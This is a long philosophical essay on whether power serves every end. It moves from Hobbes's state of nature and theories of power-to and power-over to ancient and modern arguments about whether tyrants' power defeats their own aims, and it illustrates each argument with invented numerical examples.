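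In *Power in the State of Nature, Power in Civil Society* (1991), the political scientist James Read asks whether power in Hobbes is zero-sum, so that one person's gain is always another's loss. *Leviathan*'s definition doesn't require this, since two people can both have the means to get what they want. But in *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes treated power as positional. He wrote that one man's power resists another's and that power is therefore only the excess of one over the other, which means that equal powers cancel out when they oppose each other.

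Read explains that people who cannot trust each other have to act as if every gain for one were a loss for another. The outcome is worse than zero-sum, because nearly everyone loses. Likewise, the two farms are worth 20 together if both owners stay peaceful, but only 6 if one or both arm.

Read thinks power is only partly zero-sum once a sovereign makes trust possible. People can then trade and build, and nearly all of them become better able to get what they want. But the power to command is still zero-sum by definition, because those who obey are supposed to act on the commander's will and not their own. He compares it to an army, in which a general commands a colonel and a colonel commands a sergeant, never the reverse. Hobbes says the subjects' power vanishes in the presence of the sovereign's, although he also says a monarch's riches and power come only from the riches and strength of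 his subjects.

Read thinks that the definition in *The Elements of Law* accurately describes power in *Leviathan*'s state of nature. Field thinks that by *Leviathan* Hobbes had shifted his emphasis from how powers cancel out to how they combine and grow. Both are probably partly right, because the state of nature contains enemies, whose strengths cancel out, and allies, whose strengths add up.

### The dispute over what starts the war

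In the farm example, moderates go to war because each reasons sensibly about what the other might do. Several modern philosophers have explained Hobbes's war similarly, using game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Moehler notes that David Gauthier, in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), treated the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma that people face once, while Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton treated it as one they face repeatedly.

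In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, attacking is the better choice whatever the other person does. The farm example would become a prisoner's dilemma if arming beside a peaceful neighbour were worth 12 to Anne instead of 6, since she would then arm even if she were certain that Ben would not. If the same people face the dilemma repeatedly, attacking can stop being the better choice, because someone who attacks today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow.

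Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, rejects both versions in favor of a game in which each side prefers peace as long as the other keeps it. The farms, as they stand, work this way. An assurance game fits Hobbes's moderates better, since they would be glad to stay within modest bounds, but it does not fit people who enjoy conquest. A combined model called the assurance dilemma allows for both kinds of people and is closest to the example with a hundred households. Chung, in *Hobbes's State of Nature* (2015), objects that most existing models miss what Hobbes considered the primary cause of conflict, uncertainty rather than selfishness.

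This account may owe more to game theory than to Hobbes. *Conflict in Leviathan* (2006) makes this criticism of Kavka and Hampton. Kavka called his theory "Hobbesian" rather than attributing it to Hobbes. Hampton set out to reconstruct Hobbes's own theory but ended up discussing what Hobbes "meant to say".

Leo Strauss, in *The Political Philosophy of Hobbes* (1936), traced the conflict to vanity instead. He thought that people naturally want to feel superior and to have others recognise it, and that only the fear of violent death brings them to their senses. *The Elements of Law* provides good evidence for this. In it, Hobbes compares life to a race with no prize except being in front, and describes felicity as continually passing the next person ahead. But in *Leviathan* felicity is success in getting what one wants, which a person could have without being ahead of anyone. According to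 Field, Strauss noticed that power had become more important in Hobbes's later account and thought that Hobbes was hiding the moral basis of his theory. Field attributes the change to a new view of what enables people to reach their ends, not to concealment.

Abizadeh (2011) argues in *Hobbes on the Causes of War* that the main source of war is disagreement. People are fearful and easily offended, and they take a difference of opinion as a sign of contempt. Hobbes's remark that people fight over "a different opinion" supports this reading. On this view, the sovereign must keep the peace not only by punishment but also by settling the meaning of disputed words, keeping disagreement out of public life and rooting out subversive doctrines.

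In a later article, *Glory and the Evolution of Hobbes's Disagreement Theory of War*, Abizadeh argues that *Leviathan* drops Hobbes's earlier claim that war comes mainly from vain people who pursue domination. It keeps a revised version of another early argument, that people provoke each other whenever they compare themselves. This account of how Hobbes's view of glory changed is plausible, but people who enjoy conquest still appear in chapter 13, where they give moderate people a reason to be afraid.

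Mark (2018), in *The Natural Laws of Good Manners*, points out that glory causes conflict in two ways, through competition for recognition and through violent sensitivity to insult. Interpreters have usually treated the sensitivity as a result of the competition. The difference matters for the claim that people must keep seeking more power, because someone who wants to come first can never let a rival catch up, while someone who only wants to avoid insult might be satisfied with ordinary respect.

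If people fight mainly from insecurity, power is a means that almost anyone could need, whatever else they want. But if they fight mainly from vanity, they seek power for one particular end, and people without that end have less reason to seek it. Hobbes says enemies in the state of nature mostly seek their own preservation and only sometimes pleasure, so insecurity seems to be the larger cause of conflict in *Leviathan*. Still, the moderates would have much less to fear if nobody enjoyed conquest or fought over insults.

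### How much Hobbes proves

Every step of Hobbes's argument depends on the claim that power is useful for almost any purpose, and he establishes that claim. His wide definition of power makes it easy to establish, but his point that friends and followers help with almost any purpose does not depend on the definition.

Hobbes needs only part of the accumulation claim. To show that people without a government will end up in a state of war, he has to show that enough moderates would arm instead of waiting, not that more power is always worth having. The farm example supports this smaller claim when nobody enforces peace, unarmed people stand to lose nearly everything, and fear of the neighbours is high enough. If p is only 40 per cent, Anne should stay as she is.

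Hobbes does not show that fear is always high enough. In the introduction to *Leviathan*, he asks readers to check his account of the passions by looking into themselves, and says there is no other way to prove such a doctrine. A reader who tries this may well find distrust in herself, but she cannot learn this way whether 40 or 60 per cent of her neighbours are about to arm.

Another gap in Hobbes's argument is that he attributes a restless desire for power to all mankind but explains it by insecurity. The sovereign is supposed to make people's lives and property reasonably secure, so if a subject in a well-governed country still wants more and more power, Hobbes needs another explanation. It could be rivalry, the love of glory, or the influence of society, which Rousseau and C. B. Macpherson later emphasised.

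In chapter 13 of Leviathan, Hobbes claims that people must increase their dominion over others to preserve themselves, and that this ought therefore to be allowed. He does not prove that it is necessary. Each person a conqueror subdues may also plot against him, and by Hobbes's own account even the weakest of them could kill him. Hobbes's case for government does not need the claim either. It requires only that some people will try to rule others, from fear or for pleasure, and that this makes life without a government intolerable. More moderate people then accept domination by a sovereign to be safe, not to rule anyone themselves.

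## Is power the ability to act or the ability to rule others?

Hobbes defined power in *Leviathan* as the means to a future good and in *The Elements of Law* as the excess of one man's power over another's. Later writers built a tradition on each definition, the first treating power as power-to and the second as power-over. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, finds it a pleasant irony that both ideas appear in Hobbes.

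If power is control over other people, then anyone who seeks power seeks control, and the domination claim is true by definition. If power is the ability to act, the claim needs an argument.

Hobbes's two definitions of power are closer than they look. Just before he introduces the "excess" in *The Elements of Law*, he says that anyone who expects a future pleasure must think he has some power to attain it. This is already much the same idea as in *Leviathan*. Subtracting one man's power from another's makes sense only when the two men oppose each other, as enemies do in the state of nature.

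If two men push a cart from opposite ends, the stronger can move it where he likes even if he cannot make the other man push it for him. Being stronger than others therefore does not by itself give a person control over them, though it often helps him get it.

### Power as a hold over people

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) defined power as the chance that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance", in the translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The version in Who Rules America's *studying power*, "even against the resistance of others", makes it clearer that nobody has to resist. A landlord whose tenants always pay on time still has power in this sense if he could collect the rent from a tenant who refused.

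The American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do". He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. He has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman at a crossing where most traffic goes straight ahead does have power if he orders the cars to turn and they turn. Dahl then built a numerical measure of power by comparing what B does with what B would have done otherwise.

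Dahl saw power as always a relation between people or groups. He called a president's veto, patronage and charm the "base" of the president's power, and described the base as inert until the president uses it to change what somebody does. Many of the powers Hobbes listed, such as riches and reputation, would be bases in Dahl's scheme. A woman with a full barn and no neighbours has the means to eat all winter, so she has power in Hobbes's sense, but not in Dahl's, because there is nobody whose behaviour she could change.

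Dahl noticed an odd consequence of his approach. Suppose a boy would stay at home if his father said nothing, but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. The father has changed what his son does, so Dahl was willing to call this "negative power", though he admitted that people do not ordinarily think of it as power. It is no use to a father who wants the lawn mown, at least until he learns to ask for the opposite. So even reliable influence over other people is not automatically a means to anything.

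Dahl's critics thought he had looked for power in too few places. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the social theorist Steven Lukes sorted the debate into three "dimensions". An invented town, where a factory's smoke is making people ill, can illustrate them. In the one-dimensional case, residents propose a limit on smoke, the factory owner opposes it, and the council votes with the owner. Dahl had studied open conflicts like this in New Haven, Connecticut, and concluded that no single elite ruled the city, because different groups won on different issues.

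In the two-dimensional case, the owner gets the council's chairman to keep the proposal off the agenda, so there is no vote for a researcher to study. Dahl's definition can cover this case, since the council would have held a vote if the owner had not intervened, but a researcher who counts only the winners of votes will miss it. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had made this criticism in 1962.

Lukes added the three-dimensional case. Here the owner also owns the local newspaper, which has persuaded residents that the smoke is harmless, so nobody proposes a limit. This may be the most effective kind of power, but it is the hardest to prove. Residents who say nothing may believe the newspaper, be afraid to complain, or have decided that their jobs matter more than clean air. To show that the owner has this kind of power over them, an observer has to know what they would want if they were better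 informed.

In 1974 Lukes thought that all three views shared the idea that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. This is narrower than Dahl's definition. A policeman who turns cars away from a collapsed bridge exercises power over the drivers by Dahl's definition, because he gets them to do something they would not otherwise do, but not by Lukes's, because he saves their lives.

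### Power as an ability

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin used the word's origins to argue that power is the ability to act. "Power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able". In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she concluded that power is anything that makes somebody able to do something. A word's origins are weak evidence of what it means now, because meanings often change. But people still talk about the power to walk or to remember without meaning control over anyone.

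Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, makes a stronger argument from the word "can". To say that someone can do a thing is to say that he has the power to do it, so Dahl's definition amounts to saying that A has power over B if A has the power to get B to do something. Parietti objects that this is circular. That is true if the aim is to explain power from scratch, but the definition can still explain power-over to someone who already understands power-to. This suggests that power-to is the more basic idea. Lukes had come to accept this by 2005, though he said he was still more interested in studying power-over.

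The philosopher Peter Morriss defined power as the capacity "to effect outcomes", which means accomplishing them, not just influencing them. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, borrows Morriss's example of a man who takes out his wallet to give alms, and a thief sees it and robs him. The man helped cause the robbery, but nobody would say he exercised power, because he did not want to be robbed. Abizadeh concludes that the core of power is the capacity to obtain what one might want. This is very close to Hobbes's means to a "future apparent good", and it explains why the father who sends his son swimming by mistake does not seem powerful.

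Hannah Arendt also thought of power as an ability, but one that people have only together, the human ability "not just to act but to act in concert". She said that it springs up when people act together and vanishes when they disperse. She distinguished it from strength, force and violence. On her view, a lone gunman who makes a crowd lie on the floor is using violence and has no power.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that Arendt had left out the strategic side of power, in which people impose their will on others. His objection seems right, since most people would want a theory of power to cover soldiers who seize the government and are obeyed out of fear. Arendt also treated power as an end in itself, so her account cannot simply be added to an argument that power is a means. But she was right that people can do together what none of them could do alone, whatever we call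 that ability, and Weber's definition does not highlight it.

### Attempts to join the two

Some theorists think the two sides are describing the same thing. In *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, Pansardi (2011) rejects the usual contrast between power-over as a relation among people and power-to as something an individual has. She argues that power-to also refers to social relations, and that the two are aspects of a single concept of social power. She says both consist in changing "someone else's incentive structure" and obtaining a specific outcome (quoted in *Conversation analysis and power*).

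A woman who buys a car has the power to get it because her money gives the dealer a reason to hand over the keys, which fits Pansardi's account well. But if the dealer sells to anyone with the asking price, she doesn't change his incentives, whereas a robber with a gun would. If both the customer and the robber have power over the dealer, the term no longer identifies what worried people about power-over. Morriss replied to Pansardi that people do depend on each other, as she stresses, but that this is a fact about how they live and doesn't change the concept of power as an ability.

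Others have tried to fit the distinctions into one scheme. The philosopher Amy Allen added "power-with", a phrase that Mary Follett seems to have introduced in 1925, according to Parietti. Allen treated power-to, power-over and power-with as features that one situation can have at once. Pitkin thought any attempt to combine power-to and power-over was a mistake, because "power" means something different in each.

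Abizadeh offers the most exact proposal, defining an agent's social power within a given social setting as her capacity to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others. Either group may be empty. This definition includes both Arendt's cooperation and Weber's resistance, and it defines social power by its outcomes, as Morriss did.

Abizadeh also offers an explanation for why so many people have thought that all social power is power-over. He says they have confused power-over with power despite resistance, and he finds the confusion already in Weber. Each kind of power can exist without the other. A smuggler who slips past the coastguard at night gets what he wants despite resistance, but he does not control the coastguard, who would arrest him if they could. Abizadeh also describes a mafia godfather whose men guess his wishes and carry them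 out before he says a word. The godfather has power over his men even though nobody is resisting him.

Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that Abizadeh's formula turns all of an agent's power into social power. If the groups of helpers and resisters can both be empty, a castaway who can climb a tree fits the formula. Kolodny drops resistance and defines an agent's social power as her capacity to effect an outcome with the assistance of some people, thereby affecting others, whom he calls "patients". The castaway's climbing affects nobody, so her ability to climb no longer counts as social power.

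Abizadeh has since pointed out that even the power to lift a boulder is partly social when other people are around, because they could stop the lifter and property rules may keep them from doing so. That is true of most boulders, but not of the castaway's tree, because nobody else is there to interfere. Kolodny's version seems better as a definition of social power. Abizadeh's is still useful for working out how somebody gets what she wants, because it requires listing who will help and who will resist.

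### A strike

Suppose a port employs 100 dockers and cannot unload ships with fewer than 60. The company has refused a pay rise but will give in if the port closes. Rosa, a docker, wants the rise. In Abizadeh's formula, she is the agent and the pay rise is the outcome. The dockers who will strike with her assist her, and the company and the dockers who keep working resist her. The setting includes a law against sacking strikers and the time of year, since the ships are full of ripe fruit.

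Rosa is one of 100 dockers, and the port closes only if at least 41 of them stay away, so she can't close it alone. Suppose 70 stay away, including Rosa, and the company pays. If she had gone to work, 69 would still have been on strike and the company would still have paid. By Dahl's test, Rosa has not got the company to do anything it would not otherwise have done. The same is true of each of the other 69, although together the 70 closed the port.

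Dahl allowed groups to count as actors, so he could say the union has power over the company. But his definition would give no individual striker any share in that power. Abizadeh makes this objection with an example in which three assassins push a car over a cliff, though any two would have been strong enough. No single push was necessary or sufficient, but each was a necessary part of some combination that would have been sufficient. Likewise, Rosa and any 40 of the other strikers would have closed the port, and those 40 would have failed without her. She therefore had some power to get the rise, but only with others.

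Rosa has this power without giving orders to anyone. Together, the strikers have power over the company while the strike lasts, which illustrates Abizadeh's point that power-with can be the basis of power-over. Power-over can also support power-with. If the union can fine members who go to work, its power over them helps keep enough of them at home.

The dockers may not even need a union. Abizadeh distinguishes joint intentional action from strategic coordination and from coordination that is not strategic. A strike that the dockers vote for and carry out together is a joint action. If the law forbade strikes, each might quietly stay at home because he expected the others to, which would be strategic coordination. If 70 of them left one by one for better wages at a cannery, without thinking about each other, their coordination would not be strategic, but the port would still close and the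 company might have to raise its pay.

The fruit importers show what Kolodny's amendment adds. They neither helped the strikers nor resisted them, so Abizadeh's formula leaves them out. Kolodny's formula includes them as patients because the strike affects them, leaving their cargo to rot on the ships. Their losses are just as large even though Rosa has no wish to control them and may never have thought of them.

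Having people on one's side can be an advantage even when everyone has the same formal rights. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that the usual defence of majority rule overlooks the power of numbers and so cannot explain the inequality that persistent minorities face. If 60 per cent of a town's voters always vote together, a woman in the other 40 per cent has one vote like everybody else, but too few people vote with her for her to get what she wants at any election.

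### When is control over others useful?

If power means power-to, the claim that power is useful for any end is nearly true by definition, and it holds for a castaway as much as for a king. But a castaway alone on an island has no use for power-over. It would become useful if people arrived who could hinder or help her, though even then she might do better to avoid them, trade with them or ask for their help.

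People can also have power-over that serves none of their ends. Abizadeh mentions John Stuart Mill, who deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. Mill could have used it to get his way, but he did not want to, and he could not give it up unless the law changed. People may also want a great deal of control over their own lives and none over anyone else's, and psychologists have run experiments to distinguish the desire to control one's own life from the desire to control other people's.

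Suppose a farmer needs two neighbours to help her dig a well that would be worth 100 to her. If she pays them 20 each in advance, there is a 90 per cent chance that they will finish, so her expected gain is 90 − 40 = 50. If she instead hires a guard for 30 to force them to dig, they will dig badly and try to run away. The chance of a finished well falls to 70 per cent, and her expected gain is 70 − 30 = 40. Leaving aside what she morally owes her neighbours, she does better to pay them.

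But if the neighbours are likely to take the money and disappear, so that the chance of a finished well is only 60 per cent, paying them is worth 60 − 40 = 20 and force becomes the better choice. Force would also be better if the guard cost only 10, because it would then be worth 60, more than she could get by paying even honest neighbours. So the domination claim needs at least two premises that the usefulness claim does not. Other people's behaviour must affect whether the agent gets what she wants, and controlling them must work better than the alternatives after costs.

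Hobbes had a reason to accept both premises for people without a government, because such people compete for the same things and cannot rely on each other's promises. He gave less reason to accept them for people at peace. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, he says that a man's worth is what others would give for the use of his power, which depends on their need and judgement. An able commander is worth a great deal in war, and a learned and honest judge in peace. The judge can get other people's help without conquering anyone, because they need his.

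The calculation about the well also assumes that the guard will obey. He has a weapon and the farmer may not, so he could keep his wages and take the well. She could hire a second guard to watch him, but then she would have to worry about the second. A ruler with an army may be able to make each soldier obey out of fear of the rest. The farmer has to find a guard who will help her willingly, and someone like that might rather help her dig.

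## Does the tyrant's power defeat its own ends?

The farmer who hires an armed guard has to worry about what the guard will do. Greek writers of the fourth century BC saw the same problem in the life of a tyrant, a man who ruled a city alone and above its laws, usually after seizing power. They argued that a tyrant is often worse placed than an ordinary citizen to get what he wants, because he does not know what is good for him, his desires outgrow his means, he lives in fear and his rule does not last. Their argument challenges the claim that power serves every end, which implies that a tyrant should be better placed than anyone, since he can kill, banish or rob almost anybody.

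### Doing as one pleases

In Plato's *Gorgias*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated in 1925, a young teacher of rhetoric named Polus says that orators have the most power in their cities because, like tyrants, they can have anyone they please killed or exiled. Socrates replies that orators and tyrants have the least power of all. They do whatever they think best, he says, but practically nothing that they want. He argues for this in steps:

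1. Power is a good to the person who has it. Polus insists on this.
2. When people do one thing for the sake of another, they want the result and not the act. A patient takes unpleasant medicine because he wants health, and a merchant risks a voyage because he wants wealth.
3. Killing, exiling and confiscating are acts of this kind. A tyrant does them because he thinks they will make him better off.
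4. If they make him worse off, he has done what he thought best but not what he wanted.
5. Acting in this way does him no good, so by the first step it is not power.

The obvious reply is that having an ability is different from using it wisely. A driver with a fast car and a bad map has the power to reach the coast even while she heads inland. Polus could have given up the first step and said that power is usually good for its owner, as physical strength is, although a strong man can injure himself. Hobbes's definition also avoids the conclusion, because it requires only that the good be apparent.

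Socrates tries to block this reply with an example. Suppose he hides a dagger under his arm in a crowded market and announces that he now has a tyrant's power, since anyone he chooses will drop dead. Polus says this is not great power, because the killer is sure to be punished. He then has to admit that the ability to kill counts as great power only if it brings some advantage. This is a fair point against Polus, but the man with the dagger still has the power to kill, even though he can't kill and go unpunished.

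The argument still shows that power can harm someone with poor judgement. Suppose a ruler gains 10 from each good order he gives and loses 20 from each bad one. If 60 per cent of his orders are good, he loses 2 per order on average, and the power to give twice as many orders would double his losses. He needs to be right two-thirds of the time to break even. A ruler who knew he was below that level could hold back or pay for advice, but one who thinks his judgement is excellent will do neither.

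Socrates wanted a stronger conclusion. Polus cites Archelaus, who became king of Macedonia after murdering his uncle, cousin and seven-year-old brother, as an obviously happy man. Socrates answers that Archelaus is wretched if he is unjust, because doing wrong is the greatest of evils and worse than suffering it. If that is true, gaining a throne is never worth committing murder. But Socrates also says that it can be better to execute or exile people when doing so is just. He therefore objects to injustice, and a just man could agree with him and still want all the power he could get by fair means.

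### The leaking jars

Later in the dialogue, an ambitious Athenian named Callicles says that the best way to live is to let one's desires grow as strong as possible and to have the courage and intelligence to satisfy them. Most people cannot do this, he says, so they praise self-control to hide their weakness. He thinks nothing could be worse than self-control for those born to kingship or able to win absolute power.

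Socrates asks Callicles to imagine two men who keep wine, honey and milk in jars, all of them hard to get. One man's jars are sound, so he fills them and has nothing more to worry about. The other man's jars leak, and he has to refill them day and night or suffer terribly. Callicles prefers the leaking jars. He says the man with full jars lives like a stone, and that pleasure consists in having as much as possible flow in. Socrates points out that a large inflow requires large holes, and asks whether a man with an itch would be happy if he could spend his life scratching it.

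Callicles's view is close to Hobbes's account of happiness, so the image of the jars is unlikely to persuade anyone who agrees with Hobbes. But Plato also has Socrates argue that thirst is painful and that the pleasure of drinking ends when the thirst does. If all pleasures were like this, a man who cultivated stronger desires would also cultivate stronger pains. The argument seems right about thirst and itching but less so about music, which can please people who were not suffering from the lack of it.

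Whether more power helps a man like Callicles depends on how fast his wants grow. Suppose he has 100 coins a month and his wants cost 120, so he can satisfy 83 per cent of them. If his income and his wants both double, he can still satisfy only 83 per cent, and he is 40 coins short instead of 20. But if his income doubles and his wants rise only to 180, he can satisfy them all and have 20 coins left.

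Book IX of Plato's *Republic* describes a man controlled by a single passion, whose wants keep growing. He spends his income, then borrows, then robs his own parents. He is unhappiest if he becomes a tyrant, because nothing is left to restrain him. This is a convincing picture of addiction, but the man was already like this before he had any power, and someone with steadier desires could hold the same office without becoming insatiable.

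### Fear and flattery

The *Republic* also has a thought experiment about a rich man who owns fifty slaves. He sleeps soundly in the city because the other citizens would help him if the slaves attacked. Then a god carries him, his family and his slaves to a desert where no free person can come to his aid. He would be terrified, and would have to flatter some of the slaves and promise them their freedom. According to the *Republic*, the tyrant lives like this all the time. The slave owner never had the strength to control fifty people by himself, and depended on his fellow citizens much as Hobbes's sovereign depends on his soldiers and judges.

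Xenophon gives the fullest account of the tyrant's fear in *Hiero*, an imaginary conversation between the poet Simonides and Hiero, who ruled Syracuse in the 470s BC. Simonides first argues that power serves any end. He tells Hiero that "your objects are vast, your attainment swift", and lists the horses, weapons, jewellery, houses and servants that a tyrant can enjoy.

Hiero replies that he gets little pleasure from any of it. He cannot trust praise, because people who are afraid of him will praise him anyway. He avoids drink and sleep because they leave him defenceless. He is afraid of crowds and of being alone, of having no guards and of the guards themselves. When Simonides says that soldiers on campaign post sentries and sleep well, Hiero answers that those sentries are afraid of the law. A tyrant's guards are hired men, and it is harder to find one faithful guard than hundreds of workmen.

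Simonides asks why no tyrant ever gives up such a miserable position. Hiero answers that the worst thing about tyranny is that a tyrant cannot give it up. Xenophon has him ask how a tyrant could repay everyone he has robbed, serve all the prison terms he has imposed, or give up a life for each man he has killed. Pericles used similar reasoning about the Athenian empire. A tyrant may therefore be right to keep his power even if he was wrong to take it. The inability to give up power later is a reason not to seize it in the first place.

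Hiero may be exaggerating, since a tyrant has a reason to tell a clever visitor that being a tyrant is not worth it. Simonides takes him at his word, though, and advises him to leave punishments to others, hand out the prizes himself, use his mercenaries to protect all the citizens, and spend his own money on the city. If he does, Simonides says, people will love and defend him, and he will be happy without being envied. The dialogue ends before Hiero answers.

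If this advice works, Hiero's misery comes from how he rules, not how much power he has. A benefactor may even have more power than a tyrant, since Hobbes counts friends as power. But Hiero would find it hard to change, because the families of the men he killed will not forget them when he starts awarding prizes. A ruler who had not killed anyone would find it easier.

Leo Strauss concluded in his 1948 study of Xenophon's *Hiero* that the dialogue's main purpose was to attack tyranny, according to Takakjy (2017). *On Tyranny and the Strauss-Kojeve Correspondences* (Chakravarty, 2008) instead emphasises Strauss's view that, for Xenophon, only knowledge gives anyone the right to rule. Force, election and inheritance do not, so a tyrant who listened to a wise man could in principle rule well.

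Later editions of Strauss's *On Tyranny* include a reply by the French philosopher Alexandre Kojève. Following Hegel, Kojève thought that people want recognition above all, and that a master cannot get it from slaves because he does not respect their opinion. A ruler therefore has a reason to free his subjects, so that their esteem is worth having, and to extend his state until it includes everybody. Tangent Group's *On Tyranny*, a review of the book, explains that Kojève considered modern tyranny rational because it led to this universal state, while Strauss wondered whether its citizens would only be contented slaves. Kojève's premise gives a ruler a good reason to stop terrorising people but a weaker reason to expand, because he might be satisfied with the esteem of a few good judges, and conquest is a poor way to win esteem.

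### What repression hides

The economist Ronald Wintrobe developed Hiero's complaint into a theory of modern dictatorship. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Wintrobe (1998) wrote that a dictator cannot use force or money to find out whether people really worship him or only do so because he commands it. His example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was very proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen to music. Wintrobe argued that a dictator has more reason to be afraid as his power grows, because the more people fear him, the less they tell him. If he was right, the accumulation claim is false for dictators.

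Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, modeled this reasoning mathematically and found it only partly right. They begin with the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, who was visibly shocked when a crowd jeered his speech in Bucharest in December 1989. He and his wife were dead within four days.

In the model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular. Crowds always cheer a popular ruler, but they sometimes cheer an unpopular one too, more often in a more repressive regime. After hearing the crowd, the ruler decides whether to call out the security forces. This always saves him, but it is costly, though less so in a more repressive regime because the forces are already on the payroll. If he does not call them out, the opposition can challenge him, and wins if he is unpopular.

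Suppose the ruler has a 30 per cent chance of being popular, the opposition acts only if its chance of winning is above 40 per cent, and staying in office is worth 100 to the ruler. The table compares three regimes using invented numbers.

| | Mild | Moderate | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a crowd cheers an unpopular ruler | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Cost of calling out the forces | 90 | 60 | 20 |
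| Chance that a ruler who hears cheers is popular | 68% | 46% | 32% |
| What the ruler does after cheers | Trusts them | Trusts them | Calls out the forces |
| What the opposition does after cheers | Stays at home | Challenges him | Stays at home |
| Ruler's overall chance of survival | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Ruler's average result | 50 | 44 | 80 |

In all three regimes, if the crowd jeers, the ruler knows he is unpopular and calls out the forces. If it cheers, a mild ruler can relax, because the opposition would have only a 32 per cent chance of winning. A moderate ruler would be left with 40 if he called out the forces, but trusting the cheers is worth 46 on average, so he trusts them and sometimes loses everything. A harsh ruler learns almost nothing from the cheers, but he can bear the loss from calling out the forces every time.

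A ruler who moves from mild to moderate repression is therefore less safe and worse off, as Wintrobe's argument would suggest. But harsh repression leaves him better off than mild repression did. Other numbers would give other results, but the model shows that ignorance of public opinion does not always make a more repressive ruler less secure. Gehlbach and colleagues also find that a ruler can ease the dilemma by holding elections that he partly controls, since a victory may persuade the opposition not to challenge him. The model leaves out Hiero's greatest fear because its security forces always obey.

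### How tyrants fall

Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that oligarchy and tyranny are the shortest-lived forms of government. The longest tyranny he knew of, that of Orthagoras and his descendants at Sicyon, lasted a hundred years. The next longest were at Corinth, for seventy-three and a half years, and at Athens, for thirty-five years with interruptions. The family of the real Hiero held Syracuse for only eighteen years. Aristotle attributed the long tyranny at Sicyon to the rulers' moderation, respect for the laws and care for the people.

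A few famous families are weak evidence for a general rule. A short tyranny may also be a success for the tyrant. Hiero ruled for ten years and died in office, so if he wanted power only for his own lifetime, he got it, even though the Syracusans drove out his brother Thrasybulus within a year of his death.

Aristotle described two opposite ways of preserving a tyranny. The traditional one is to get rid of outstanding people, forbid clubs, employ spies, set citizens against each other and keep them too poor and busy to conspire. This gives a tyrant power over his subjects and may keep him in office, but it leaves the city poor and divided, so his subjects can do less for him if he also wants to win wars or build temples that people will admire.

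The other way is to behave like a king, by accounting for public money, handing out honours in person and leaving punishments to the courts. Simonides recommends much the same. But Aristotle adds that the tyrant must keep enough power to rule people whether they like it or not, because otherwise he stops being a tyrant.

He also tells a story about Theopompus, a king of Sparta who accepted new magistrates with the power to check the kings. His wife asked whether he was ashamed to leave his sons less power than he had inherited. He said no, because the power he left them would last longer. If he was right, giving up some power helped his family keep the rest for longer.

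Better evidence, from modern rulers, suggests that Hiero was right to worry about the people closest to him. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, examined all 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by nonconstitutional means. He could classify 303 of them. Regime insiders, such as ministers, generals or members of the dictator's inner circle, removed 205 of those, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

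These numbers do not show how likely a dictator is to fall, because Svolik excluded leaders who died naturally or left through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He wanted cases in which the leader probably left against his will. The numbers also cannot show that the fallen leaders would have been safer with less power, since some may have fallen because they had too little to deter their rivals.

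Svolik's explanation of the coups partly supports the accumulation claim. Most dictators begin by sharing power with allies, who can threaten to rebel if the dictator takes more than his share. Each attempt to take more may provoke a rebellion, but a dictator who succeeds several times may become so strong that his allies can no longer threaten him. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for half a century, and Stalin held power until he died of a stroke. Such rulers have little to fear from their own circle, but others can still overthrow them. An uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein.

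Suppose a dictator's allies have a 5 per cent chance of overthrowing him in any year. He then has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty. He could instead make three quick grabs for more power, each with an 80 per cent chance of success. If any fails, he falls at once. If all three succeed, which has about a 51 per cent chance of happening, nobody can remove him. He should therefore leave things as they are if he wants to rule for ten years, but take the risk if he wants to rule for twenty.

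The tyrant may also be able to make himself safer by accepting limits on his power, as Theopompus did. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that dictators sometimes set up parties, councils and parliaments that constrain them, because these institutions make the regime more stable. A council that meets regularly lets the dictator's allies see whether he is keeping their agreement, so they are less likely to rebel over a false rumour.

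### Is ruling others the best life?

A tyrant could be safe, well informed and moderate in his desires and still have made a mistake. In Book VII of the *Politics*, Aristotle considers an argument very close to the accumulation claim, that supreme power is the best thing because whoever has it can do the greatest number of fine actions. It would follow that anyone who could take power from a neighbour should do so, and that even fathers and sons should show each other no consideration.

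Aristotle answers that this could be true only if robbers could gain the most desirable thing in life. He holds that equals should share power and take turns, and that no later success can make up for the wrong of seizing power from one's equals. He also finds it odd to think a statesman's job is to dominate his neighbours, willing or not, when nobody thinks a doctor's job is to coerce his patients.

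Like Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank, this reply works only for people who care about acting justly. The claim that no later success could make up for the wrong also seems too strong, since a man who seized a granary during a famine might save thousands of lives. But many people want to achieve their ends honestly, and for them some kinds of power are useless, however great.

The cases of Theopompus and the dictator who wants ten more years refute the accumulation claim, because more power can reduce a ruler's chances of staying in office, even if he cares about nothing else. They do not show that a ruler should never want more power, since the dictator who wants twenty years has a good reason to gamble. Hiero's complaints count against ruling by terror, and so mainly against the domination claim. Simonides's benefactor could go on gaining friends, money and reputation for the rest of his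 life without fearing his guards.

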